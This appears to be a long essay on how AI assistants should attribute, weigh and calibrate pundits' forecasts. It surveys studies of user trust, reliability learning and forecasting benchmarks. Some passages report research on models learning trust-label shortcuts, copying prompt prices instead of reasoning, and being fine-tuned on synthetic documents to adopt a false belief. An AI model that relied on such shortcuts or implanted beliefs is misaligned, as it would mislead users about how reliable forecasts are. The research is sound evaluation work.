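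An assistant also has to separate what somebody believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 often failed to acknowledge a belief that conflicted with what they had learned in training. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) examines the same mistake, in which a model is asked only whether the user believes a claim but checks whether the claim is true. Similarly, an assistant asked what a commentator predicts could rebut the prediction instead of reporting it. The evidence is weaker for pundits, though, because the failures in the 2024 study were worst when users stated their own beliefs.

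### How users respond to a named source

People's trust in an answer depends heavily on the source it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. The survey was part of a study by AOP, a publishers' association that benefits from the conclusion that AI companies need trusted publishers.

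If the pattern is real, "according to the newspaper" would give a guest columnist's recession forecast credibility that comes from other people's work. A newspaper earns trust mostly through its reporting, which is little evidence of how well she predicts recessions. An assistant can reduce this risk by naming the columnist first and mentioning the newspaper only as the place where she published.

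Users also find it hard to learn from experience whether to trust an assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss physics, probability and logic questions with an assistant that argued for one of two answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, which the researchers regard as no real difference.

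A user who asks about a recession in 2027 won't learn whether the forecast was right for a year or more, so the answer itself has to make clear how uncertain the forecast is. It is unclear how much a hedge would help, because Jones and colleagues varied the assistant's accuracy but not how confidently it spoke.

### What a full attribution contains

Attribution means saying who made a prediction, when, how firmly and under what conditions. A user who has to decide how much to rely on the prediction needs a few more details:

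| Part | What to include |
|---|---|
| Author | Name and relevant role, without praise such as "leading" |
| Date | When the person made the forecast, and any later revision |
| Strength | The original hedge or probability |
| Conditions | Anything that has to happen first |
| Deadline | When the event should have happened, and what would count |
| Record | Results of earlier predictions on the subject, or a note that none turned up |
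| Stake | Money, a job or a public position that depends on the outcome |
| Assistant's own estimate | A separate sentence, with the main reason for it |

Quoting the original hedge is usually better than translating it. If an economist wrote "probably" and the assistant reports "a 70% chance", the user will think she gave a number. To interpret the word, the assistant can say "she wrote 'probably', which I take to mean about 70%".

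A description of a forecaster's record should give the number of predictions, their subject and who scored them. "Right on 12 of 20 dated forecasts about the US economy, by one newspaper's count" is useful, but "has a strong track record" is only another authority cue. When the assistant finds no record, it should say so without suggesting that the forecaster has done badly. Perplexity made a similar mistake in one answer that the BBC and EBU collected. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

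When an assistant mentions a forecaster's stake in a prediction, it should name something the user can check, such as a fund she manages. It can report that she would profit from a recession, but it usually can't know that this is why she predicted one.

The assistant's estimate needs its own sentence so that users don't attribute it to the forecaster. If an economist expects a recession and the assistant puts the probability at about 15%, writing "The economist expects a recession, with a probability of about 15%" merges their views into one that neither holds.

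### Three answers about a recession

Suppose a user asks, "I read that economists expect a recession next year. Is that right?" The assistant traces the story to the column of November 10. A poor answer would be:

> Yes, leading economists are warning of a recession in 2027, so it may be wise to start preparing now.

This repeats the user's mistake about how many economists there are, drops the hedge and the condition, and adds advice that the economist never gave. An adequate answer fits in about the same space as a text message:

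> Probably not. The story comes from one economist, who wrote in November that a recession was likely if the Federal Reserve raised interest rates this winter. I'd put the chance of one starting next year at about 15%.

The full answer adds what someone would need before acting on the forecast. Suppose the economist's column also discloses that she advises a bond fund:

> Probably not. The story comes from a November 10 column by one economist, who wrote that the US would "probably" have a recession by the end of 2027 if the Federal Reserve raised interest rates this winter. She didn't give a probability or define "recession". I found no scored record of her earlier forecasts, which is normal for columnists. She advises a bond fund that could gain if a recession pushed interest rates down. I estimate about a 15% chance that a recession starts in 2027. Recessions have started in six of the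 past 47 years. Professional forecasters surveyed this summer saw about a one-in-five chance that output would fall in any given quarter of early 2027, but a single quarter of falling output isn't a recession.

The adequate answer is enough for someone curious about a headline. The full answer suits a user who plans to sell shares, postpone hiring or quote the economist in an article. If the assistant can't tell which kind of user it has, it can give the adequate answer and offer the full one.

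A user who gets three paragraphs about every forecast will start to skip them, and may miss the one time the forecaster's financial interest matters. If the assistant has room to add only one thing to the adequate answer, it should add the detail that would most change how much the user relies on the forecast.

### Elon Musk's two forecasts

At the end of August 2026, Elon Musk posted that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He excluded physical work, which he called "shaping atoms". In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, compared this with Musk's April 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025.

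| | April 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI smarter than any one human | AI superhuman at anything digital |
| Strength | "My guess", "probably" | "will be able to" |
| Deadline | Around the end of 2025 | End of 2027 |
| Time allowed | About 20 months | 16 months |
| Result by December 2026 | Missed | Still open |

Marcus argued that all Musk did was "quietly push back the date". That is a little unfair, because Musk's first prediction compares AI with any single person, while his second covers every digital task and would fail if AI stayed below a superhuman level at just one of them. Musk was also less certain the first time. If "probably" meant 70%, his miss has a Brier score of 0.49, and reporting that he said it "will" happen would raise the score to 1. But both predictions were that AI would surpass people within two years, so the first is relevant to anyone who asks about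 the second.

News reports had already altered the new forecast. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) kept the strong claim in its headline, but its summary weakened it, saying Musk predicted that AI would "match or exceed" human abilities in nearly all digital work. If AI only equals people at most digital work by the end of 2027, the summary will look right even though what Musk actually said will have been wrong.

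The date then changed as well. In September, Mehta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that Musk expected AI to outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. The headline's "by 2028" could mean by the start or the end of that year. An assistant answering in December should give the August forecast with its date and add that Musk later mentioned 2028 in a broader claim.

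Both men have a stake. Musk runs companies that develop AI and robots, and their value depends partly on what investors expect of the technology. Marcus says the forecasts are meant to drive up share prices, but that is his inference. He has publicly opposed such forecasts for years. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars against each of these two forecasts, and Musk didn't respond to either offer. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an open letter by Marcus, explains that the 2024 offer grew to $10 million when an investor joined in. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) had already challenged Musk's views on the future of AI.

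Since Musk accepted neither of the million-dollar bets, Marcus stands to gain no money from them, but his reputation still depends partly on Musk being wrong. That doesn't affect the quotations, which anyone can check, but it matters for his judgements. In the same post, for example, Marcus wrote that AI had solved roughly none of the ten challenges he had set in 2024, so he both chose the challenges and judged the results. An assistant should look for someone else's assessment before repeating that count.

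A short answer on the August forecast could read:

> Musk wrote in August 2026 that AI would be superhuman at all digital tasks by the end of 2027. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and that didn't happen. He runs companies that would benefit if people believed the new forecast.

The assistant doesn't need to mention Marcus in this answer, because it can cite Musk's own words for both predictions. If it relies on Marcus for the comparison or for a judgment of Musk's record, it should name him and mention the bets.

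### What developers ask of their models

Leading developers' published rules cover parts of this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* favors ordinary language over percentages, so an assistant could replace the 15% in the adequate answer with "probably not". The spec's rule against misleading omissions could require the assistant to mention that a forecaster got nine of ten similar predictions wrong.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for "calibrated uncertainty", even where the evidence conflicts with the positions of official bodies. It also asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, not to share its own opinions on them.

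When a forecast is political, an assistant can report both sides' predictions fairly without treating them as equally likely. Suppose a user asks whether a tax cut will cause a recession, and commentators disagree along party lines. The assistant can reasonably decline to say whether the tax cut is a good idea, since that is partly a question of values. It can still give the probability of a recession if the tax cut passes, because that is a question about events and answering it doesn't mean endorsing the tax cut.

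### Neutral reports, records or an estimate

Designers could choose among three policies for how an assistant handles predictions. The assistant could report who predicted what and leave the judgement to the user. It could report the predictions along with each forecaster's track record. Or it could start with its own estimate and use other people's forecasts as background.

Neutral reporting is safest for the assistant, which only has to get the quotation right. It also suits a user who wants to know what a particular person said. But it helps least with working out what will happen, because the user has to choose between forecasters by their names and titles. Marcus criticizes journalists for reporting Musk's predictions this way, without examining his earlier ones, and notes that political reporters question people's records and motives all the time.

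Where a forecaster's track record exists, adding it gives the user something better than fame to go on. An assistant that starts with its own estimate answers the question most directly and doesn't depend on anyone's record, but one mistake reaches everyone who asks. When thousands of people read different columnists, some of the columnists' errors cancel out, which doesn't happen if those people all rely on one assistant. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that users would be slow to notice bad estimates.

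The assistant should start with its own estimate if the user asks what will happen, and with the forecaster's prediction if the user asks what the forecaster expects. In the second case, it should add the forecaster's record if the user seems likely to rely on the prediction.

### Fairness to the people named

One objection to this approach is that track records are patchy. Almost nobody scores the predictions of obscure columnists, while journalists collect the blunders of famous people. Gizmodo, for example, published a list of Musk's worst predictions and broken promises, which can't serve as a track record because it leaves out whatever he got right. If assistants mentioned every failure they could find, the people with the most critics would look like the worst forecasters.

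An assistant can avoid much of this by using a person's hit rate only if someone counted both the hits and the misses. Otherwise, it can mention an earlier forecast if it closely resembles the new one, but should present it as a single case. One miss is weak evidence, since with the 50% prior used earlier, it lowers a forecaster's estimated hit rate only to 48%. Ten misses out of ten would lower it to 33%. Musk's 2024 forecast is therefore useful context for his new one, but it doesn't show that he is usually wrong.

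Naming a pundit's failed predictions could also be politically slanted, because whoever compiles the record chooses the period and the criteria, and those choices can favour one side. The Hamilton College students' finding that liberal pundits predicted better, for example, came from a single election cycle.

An assistant should apply the same rule to everyone and give the period each score covers. If it brings up a conservative's failed election forecast, it should also bring up a liberal's forecast that was equally wrong and relevant. One side may still score worse over some period because its forecasts were worse. Hiding that result would also be a bias, but the assistant should describe it cautiously if the period is short.

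Omitting a hedge can also be unfair to the forecaster. If a columnist gave a 30% chance of a recession in 2027 and an assistant reported that "she predicted a recession in 2027", she could be wrongly blamed for a failed prediction if no recession came.

A third worry is that assistants would become judges of people's reputations. They talk to far more people than any newspaper does, and they make mistakes. In the BBC and EBU study, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man was exonerated, but they had reopened it during his appeal. The BBC journalist who checked the answer called it "materially unfair" to the police. A false claim that a named economist has missed every recession since 1990 could do her more harm, and in many countries it could be defamatory.

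An assistant should never give someone's record from memory. It should link to the count behind it or to the original forecasts, so that the user and the forecaster can check them. It should also avoid verdicts on the person, such as "unreliable" or "discredited", which go beyond what most records can show. A toolkit by the BBC and EBU lists an over-confident tone as an error in its own right, and that applies to statements about people as much as to those about events.

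Assistants influence reputations even when they don't mention a forecaster's record. Calling someone "a leading economist" raises her standing without any evidence that she forecasts well, and it puts less famous people who may forecast better at a disadvantage. Public figures who make predictions to a large audience can fairly expect others to check those predictions against what happened. There is less reason to bring up a private person's old wrong guess on a small blog, unless the user is about to rely on that person's next one.

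## Training models to give weight to accurate sources

An assistant can word a prediction carefully and still give a famous commentator more weight than his record deserves. Simple remedies tend to affect good and bad sources alike. Prompts that told models to verify statistics also lowered their trust in valid ones, and removing the source direction from a model's activations would probably make it less responsive to accurate sources too. Some training could make the problem worse by rewarding models for following any hint. Developers would need to tie a source's influence to how often it has been right. They could try to do this through the documents a model learns from, rewards for accurate forecasts, or a record of each source's accuracy kept outside the model.

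### Learning from documents

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn which sources are reliable just by reading them. They fine-tuned (further trained) a model with 2.8 billion parameters on texts about 4,000 famous people, with most of the names replaced by made-up aliases. Some texts defined an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Others were questions with answers, such as what xyz did ("Queen").

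Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters that meant nothing to the model at first. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. A definition with the unreliable tag might state that "abc" is Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions.

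The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more accurately when a definition had the reliable tag, although the second stage didn't reward it for treating the tags differently. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it increased with model size.

The effect also depended on how well the tags predicted whether a definition was true. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the model correctly ignored the tags. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though its training included answers that contradicted those false definitions. A model that treated pundits this way would let a good reputation outweigh evidence that a particular forecast was wrong.

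Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that, after the first stage of training, an adjustment that helps the model learn a definition with the reliable tag may also improve its answers about that alias. They found that the adjustments for these two tasks did point in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag. The second explanation is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable kind. But a simple classifier couldn't identify a definition's tag from the model's activations, so the model probably doesn't check the tag when it answers.

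The researchers call neither explanation conclusive. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with definitions that carried a completely new tag than with those that carried the reliable one. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag.

Later work has added another interpretation but little evidence from realistic text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of its earlier training data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used more realistic text, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model adopted the claim to the same extent whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions,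 fictional ones or none. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly.

These findings are compatible, because the training data in the tag experiment showed each source being right or wrong many times, while the synthetic documents all agreed and contained no evidence of who had been right before. Ordinary training text probably falls in between. A column that predicts a recession and the statistics that later refute it are both on the web, but in separate documents written a year or more apart. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, notes that models often don't see several documents together in training, let alone several on the same subject.

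Developers could make the connection easier to learn by labelling each document with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of training documents and found that models learned faster. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens (pieces of words) to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels giving each document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. Neither study tested labels giving an author's forecasting record, which is a different kind of information.

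### Learning from how events turned out

A more direct method is to reward the model for accurate forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues including Philip Tetlock used this method to train OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026.

All the events were over before training, so the researchers had to hide the outcomes from the model. Each question has a cutoff date, and the model receives only summaries of articles published by then. For example, one question is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before March 1, 2026, and its cutoff date is December 3, 2025. A separate system, which has no access to the forecasts, uses later articles to determine the outcome.

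The model makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt ends in a probability. One version of the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better. Training then compares each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

Suppose a model forecasts an event four times, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards, which are negative Brier scores, are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, averaging −0.30, so the advantages are −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26. Training makes the reasoning behind the last two forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the first two less likely. A forecast of 99% would have earned a higher reward on this question, but because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, exaggerating like this lowers the expected reward over many questions.

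Turtel and colleagues compared five such rules. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. The table shows results for two of the trained models on 965 new questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened. The last row shows how often the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

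| | Before training | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error | 0.110 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Correct ranking of two events | 72% | 75% | 74% |

About 28.5% of the events in the test happened, so a forecaster who gave every event that probability would have a Brier score of 0.204. Against this benchmark, training with the Brier reward raised the model's skill score from 0.09 to 0.19. Most of the visible improvement was in calibration, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often. Part of what they learned may be that most events people ask about don't happen, which requires no judgement about sources.

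The model was prompted to treat predictions and expert opinions as "evidence to weigh, not ground truth". That is good advice, but the untrained model got the same prompt, so comparing the two can't show whether the advice helped. The model also could learn little about individuals from the articles. In the ceasefire example, officials describe the talks as nearly finished, while other sources doubt that Russia will compromise. Over thousands of questions, a model might learn to discount officials' optimism about negotiations in general. It couldn't learn that one official is more reliable than another unless that official appeared repeatedly, and the study didn't test trust in individual sources.

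Turtel and two of his co-authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training, and they built the questions with its proprietary software. The limits they acknowledge include using one base model and running most versions of the training only once.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) obtained similar gains with open data and models in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The forecasting model gives an answer and its confidence *q*. It scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if the answer is wrong.

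This rule rewards the model for stating its confidence honestly, but gives it little reason to attempt hard questions. If the model has a 10% chance of being right and says so, its expected score is only 0.01, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this rule alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for each correct answer, which raises the expected score of the same guess to 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and both accuracy and the original score improved.

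After training, their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B without that training on 302 questions from May to August 2025. It was also better calibrated on science and general knowledge questions unrelated to forecasting. Retrieved news articles improved accuracy across models, but the researchers didn't vary who made the claims in those articles.

### Whether rewards for accuracy teach who is reliable

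A model can improve its forecasts without learning anything about track records. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epistemic Context Learning* by having a small model solve mathematics or programming problems with help from two AI advisers, one always right and the other always wrong. They showed the model both advisers' answers to five earlier problems and, during training, rewarded it only for correct final answers.

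The researchers then swapped the advisers' roles, so that the one with the perfect record gave a wrong answer. A model that relied on records would do very badly. In one set-up, where the advisers explained their reasoning, a model's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had 37 problems, in which case the difference is two answers. The model had evidently learned to judge the explanations and made little use of the advisers' records.

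This isn't necessarily a mistake in mathematics, where a good explanation can show that an answer is right. A pundit's argument for a recession is much weaker evidence, so the pundit's record should matter more. Training also made the models too dependent on the advisers. When both advisers gave wrong answers without explanations, the same model's accuracy fell to 5.4%, although a version trained to work alone solved 64.9% of the problems.

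Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. The model first received only the advisers' histories and was rewarded for naming the more reliable one. It then received the new problem and the advisers' answers. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 86.5% to 100% with explanations and from 73.0% to 81.1% without them. The same extra reward without separate steps lowered accuracy to 75.7% and 62.2%, respectively. When the model was shown the current problem, it could infer the reliable adviser from the current answers and ignore the history.

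This supports having an assistant assess a pundit in a separate step, before it reads the pundit's new column. But few pundits are always right or always wrong, so rewarding a model for picking the better pundit after only five predictions would often reward luck. It would make more sense to reward the model for accurately estimating how often each pundit is right.

### Keeping the record outside the model

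A developer can also leave the model unchanged and store each source's results separately. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) built a memory that does this for a model that consults six AI advisers. When someone checks an adviser's answer, the memory updates its estimate of how reliable that adviser is. The estimate depends on the content of the answer and on the kind of question, so an adviser can be rated reliable in science but not in law.

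The update is easiest to follow for one adviser and one kind of question. Call the reliability score *m*, and code a correct answer as *s* = 1 and a wrong one as *s* = −1. Then

new *m* = old *m* + *g* × (*s* − old *m*)

where *g*, the gain, determines how far one result moves the score. It equals *v* / (1 + *v*), where *v* measures how uncertain the memory still is. The uncertainty shrinks with each result, so later results move the score less. Suppose the memory starts with *m* = 0 and *v* = 1:

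| Result | Gain | New score | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 50% |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Right | 0.33 | 0.67 | 72% |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 59% |

This is shrinkage applied one result at a time. The starting uncertainty in the example gives the prior the same weight as a single prediction, which would be much too weak for pundits. A prior with the weight of 20 predictions would start with *v* = 0.05, and the first correct answer would raise the score by less than 0.05.

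The memory uses the reliability estimates to adjust how much attention the model gives each adviser's answer and to determine whether the model should consult the advisers at all. Suppose the model is right 65% of the time alone, 85% with trustworthy advice and 45% with bad advice. If the best adviser's estimated reliability is *T*, consulting gives an expected accuracy of 85% × *T* + 45% × (1 − *T*), which exceeds 65% only when *T* is above one half. If the model is right 75% of the time alone, still reaches 85% with trustworthy advice and drops to 55% with bad advice, it should consult only when *T* is above two thirds.

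Feng and colleagues tested the memory by replacing a growing share of the advisers' answers with plausible wrong ones. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on their harder set of tasks, which included science, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Misleading answers | Alone | Advisers, no memory | Advisers with memory | Questions on which it consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
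| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

The memory added 6 points when nobody tampered with the advice and 18 when nearly all of it was misleading. In the second case, much of the benefit came from not seeking advice. When the model always had to seek it, accuracy eventually fell below what the model achieved alone. Ranking sources isn't enough if all of them are bad, which could easily be true of the first ten columns in a web search.

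The memory improved results after people or programs had checked fewer than 1% of the questions, or about 170. That is a small number for AI advisers that answer thousands of questions, but it is more predictions than most pundits have on record. The advisers' answers could also be checked immediately, unlike most forecasts. For pundits, the memory would have to rely heavily on the records of similar forecasters.

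A record kept outside the model still has practical advantages over training. A developer can add a result the day a prediction resolves, without changing the model, and can correct an error that a commentator points out. The memory in *BaRe-Mem* consists of numerical weights that would mean little to the commentator, so an assistant that discusses named people should also keep the list of predictions and results behind its estimate.

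### A training set with invented commentators

These studies tested coded tags, news forecasts and AI advisers, but not pundits whose fame might mislead a model. A training set could address that problem by including invented commentators whose fame and accuracy vary independently. The predicted benefits of the proposal below would need testing.

Each training example would contain a question, a base rate, one or more commentators' predictions and whatever is known about their track records. Details such as job titles, outlets and follower counts would indicate how famous each commentator is. The designer would draw each commentator's true hit rate at random, without regard to fame, and use it to generate their past and new predictions. The model would give a probability, and its reward would be its negative Brier score.

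The designer knows how the data were generated, so the best answer can be calculated. Suppose recessions begin in 20% of years in the invented world, commentators are right half the time on average, and the prior on each commentator's accuracy has the weight of 20 predictions. Each commentator is also equally likely to be right whether or not a recession comes. The table shows what the model should answer after one of them predicts a recession.

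| Fame | Past predictions right | Estimated hit rate | Probability of a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 6 of 20 | 40% | 14% |
| Unknown | 6 of 20 | 40% | 14% |
| Famous | No record | 50% | 20% |
| Unknown | 14 of 20 | 60% | 27% |
| Famous | 14 of 20 | 60% | 27% |
| Unknown | 70 of 100 | 67% | 33% |

Many examples should come in pairs. In some pairs, the designer would swap only the commentators' fame, leaving the right answer the same, and in others would swap their records, changing the right answer. The set should also include commentators who copy each other and cases in which every source is useless. Following Zhou and colleagues, the designer could have the model first estimate each commentator's hit rate from the record alone, and reward it separately for predicting how that person did on further questions.

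### How the training could go wrong

The model might learn to ignore commentators, because the reward for using them properly is small. In the table's invented world, a model that always answers 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.160. Making the best use of the commentator who was right 70 times out of 100 only improves the score to 0.148. The outcome of a single question changes the score far more, since an answer of 20% scores 0.04 if no recession comes and 0.64 if one does. The designer could increase the reward by including some very accurate commentators and questions whose base rate is near 50%. On such questions, a commentator who is right 90% of the time can improve the expected score from 0.25 to 0.09. The designer could also score answers by their squared distance from the calculated best answer, which gives the same incentive on average but removes the effect of luck.

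The opposite danger is that the model learns to treat fame as a sign of accuracy, which could happen by accident if the set has too few commentators. If fame is assigned randomly, its correlation with accuracy would typically be about 0.23 in either direction among 20 commentators, but about 0.02 among 2,000.

In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models evidence labeled as coming from high-trust or low-trust sources. The labels were supposed to affect the models' confidence but not their verdicts. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on correct verdicts, 15.0% of its confident verdicts changed when the labels were swapped, up from 10.5% before training. The reward did not include source trust, but the evidence refuted every training claim that had a low-trust source, which may have taught the model to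 rely on the labels.

Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, keeping the same correct verdict. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced changes caused by the labels by 7% to 35% in four of six tests. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it had no detectable effect. Pairs that differ only in fame are therefore a sensible precaution, but they may not be enough. They could also teach a model that credentials never matter, so the training set should include medical questions on which a physician is more reliable than a first-year student.

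Leaked outcomes are a third problem, especially if the designer mixes in real events. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, and training on the questions before fixing the leaks made their model worse at forecasting. Invented columns can leak the outcome less obviously. If a language model writes them with access to the outcome, its arguments for the wrong outcome may be weaker or contain odd mistakes. The trained model could then learn to spot those mistakes, which real pundits wouldn't make. To prevent this, the designer should have the columns written before choosing the outcome, or by a model without access to it.

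Finally, the model could give good probabilities but describe its sources carelessly. Turtel and colleagues rewarded only the final number, so their method would not penalize a model for writing "experts expect a recession" alongside a well-calibrated forecast of 27%. The wording needs its own training signal, such as a check that the answer keeps the forecaster's name and the prediction's date, hedges and conditions.

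*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) offers a method for part of this training. It measures whether a piece of outside information, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, influenced the model's answer. It then rewrites the model's closing statement to name that source, or to say "none", and fine-tunes the model on the corrected version. For an influential source, the statement adds that the model would not have given the answer without it. That wording suits a question with one right answer better than a forecast. If a column moved a forecast from 20% to 27%, for example, an honest statement would have to include the size of the change.

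## Testing whether a model's deference follows accuracy

A developer who trains a model to give accurate sources more weight needs to test whether the training worked. Most existing tests measure something else. Forecasting benchmarks score a model's final probability, which can be good even if the model used its sources badly. Sycophancy tests cover only pressure from users, and Kumar and Chopra found that a model can resist users but still follow sources.

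### What ForecastBench measures

ForecastBench releases a new round of questions every two weeks. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe rounds of 500 questions, half of which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the other half from data series, for example by asking whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen by a certain date. All the questions are about the future, so no model can have read the answers in training.

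Some questions are much harder than others, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the adjusted score is

adjusted score = (*p* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

where *p* is the model's forecast, *m* is the market price on the day forecasts are due, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the market says 60%, the model says 70%, and the event happens. The model's score is 0.09 − 0.16, or −0.07. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always matches the market gets zero.

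The prompts for this leaderboard include a market price from about ten days earlier, and some models copied it. GPT-4.5 gave exactly that price for 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. It had the best score of any model on market questions at the time. Copying a good source isn't a mistake, but we can't tell from the score whether the model had any reason to think the source was good.

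*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examined how including the price in the prompt affects models' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own comparison models with and without the price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, these models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts worse. Of 527 entries on the benchmark, 442 did significantly worse than the price in the prompt.

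Those paired runs come close to testing deference, but they use only one kind of source, which is usually accurate. A model that copied any number it saw would do as well as one that deferred only to accurate sources. To find out whether deference follows accuracy, the test also needs sources that are often wrong.

### Whether models revise their forecasts as people do

Another approach is to measure how far a model changes its forecast when it reads something new. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) did this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They treated each new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, and searched the previous week's news for the article most similar to the comment. This gave them 1,613 pairs of a question and an article, with some questions appearing more than once.

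Six small open-weight models forecast each question before and after seeing the news item. The researchers compared each model's revision with the movement in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. They didn't use the outcome because scoring against it can penalize a sensible revision. If a scandal makes a candidate less likely to win and she wins anyway, a forecaster was still right to lower the forecast when the scandal broke.

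When the models stated their confidence, it moved in the same direction as the crowd's forecast in 22% to 35% of cases, with "no change" counted as a direction. Random guessing among the three directions would be right 33% of the time, so the paper's summary that models "often track the correct update direction" is generous. The scale may have contributed to the poor result, because the models answered in whole numbers from 1 to 10 while even a small movement by the crowd counted as a change. A model that stayed at 6 while the crowd went from 60% to 63% was marked wrong. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

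The models also changed their forecasts too little. Showing them all the earlier news on a question made the two larger reasoning models agree with the crowd less often. Telling the models the crowd's current forecast brought no measurable improvement, although GPT-4.5 had improved a lot by copying such a forecast. The models that didn't improve had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

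The study measures responses to news in general, without varying who reported it or how reliable they were. The crowd's forecast may also have changed for reasons that the chosen article didn't mention. The questions date from after October 2023, but the models' developers haven't disclosed when the training data end, so the data may include some of the outcomes. If they do, a model would have no reason to revise its forecasts for those events and would appear to ignore the news.

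### Keeping the outcome out

Leaked outcomes could also make a model look good at choosing sources. Suppose two commentators disagreed about a 2024 election, and the model learned the result in training. It will favor the commentator who was right, even if it has no information about either one's record.

Telling the model to pretend that it is 2024 doesn't remove its information about later events, and restricting a web search by date doesn't reliably keep that information out either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that websites update old pages without changing the date, and that sidebars and comments can contain recent news. Google also ranks results from 2022 with its current algorithm, which may favour pages that later events made important.

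Search results that leak later information can greatly improve forecast scores. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Forecasts based on clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than always predicting 50%. With pages that leaked heavily, the score improved to 0.10.

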